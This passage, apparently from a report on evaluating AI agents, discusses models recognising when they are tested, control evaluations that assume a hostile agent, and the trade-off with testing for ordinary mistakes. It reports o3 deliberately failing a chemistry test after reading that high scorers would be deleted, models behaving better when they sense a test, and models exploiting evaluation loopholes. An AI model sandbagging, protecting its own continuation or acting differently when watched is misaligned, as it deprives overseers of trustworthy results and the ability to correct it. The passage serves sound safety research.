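An agent's behaviour can also change after the test. Yu and colleagues can guarantee that their gate keeps average harm within a chosen budget, but only if future runs resemble the ones they used to set its threshold. Future runs may differ if the model or the kind of task changes, or if the agent adapts to the gate.

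### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families. These scores may overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the question directs their attention to it. They would understate the ability if a model answered dishonestly.

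A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which a hidden note told OpenAI's o3 that models with high scores on a chemistry test would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

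Studies disagree about how much awareness of being tested affects models' behavior in general. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests made it more likely to misbehave in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator withheld its assessment of a leading model because the model had mentioned being tested too often for the evaluator to trust the results.

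Long tests give a model more opportunities to notice something artificial. If each step had an independent 1% chance of revealing the test, the model would find out in about 98% of 400-step runs. A model that behaved well from then on would do less harm in the test than in real use. Its honest runs might also be unusually careful, which would set the honest baseline too low and cause false alarms later.

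Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is along with its results. For accumulating harm, testers could also compare the harm per step before and after the model first shows signs of recognising the test. A drop would suggest that recognition affected the result, but the lack of a drop would be only weak evidence that it didn't, because models can recognise a test without saying so.

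### Assuming the worst

In a control evaluation, testers reduce this problem by telling the model to attack, so that they can design safeguards for a model that tries to do as much harm as it can. They assume the worst case so that the safeguards don't depend on the model's good intentions, for which the evidence is fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts, found that models were distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often than before.

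However, the assumption is only as strong as the attacker. If a model attacks clumsily or deliberately underperforms, researchers can partly compensate by training models to attack or by having people plan the attacks, but neither method shows what a more capable model would do.

One could also reasonably object that the worst case may be the wrong one to use for scoring. Experts disagree about whether AI systems will ever escape human control, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that current systems do not consistently show the necessary abilities outside the laboratory. That assessment covers evidence published before December 2025. The break-ins of 2026 have since shown that models can do real damage outside a test environment, but those break-ins were reckless and conspicuous rather than patient sabotage.

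Planning for such a saboteur can leave a company exposed to ordinary failures. In the earlier inspection game, the best policy against an attacker left 360 minor steps unchecked, because an attacker would gain more elsewhere. An agent that makes honest mistakes does not choose where to make them, and might make most of them in those 360 steps. A worst-case test would not reveal these errors. It could also lead the company to reject a cheap check because a clever attacker would evade it, even though the check would catch most drift and carelessness.

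Assuming that an agent is hostile is most valuable when a single failure would be permanent or cost more than the company can absorb, since there may be no chance to learn from the first one. For small losses that the company can reverse, realistic mistakes deserve at least as much testing. The company should keep the two sets of results separate, because averaging them would require guessing how often its agents will be hostile.
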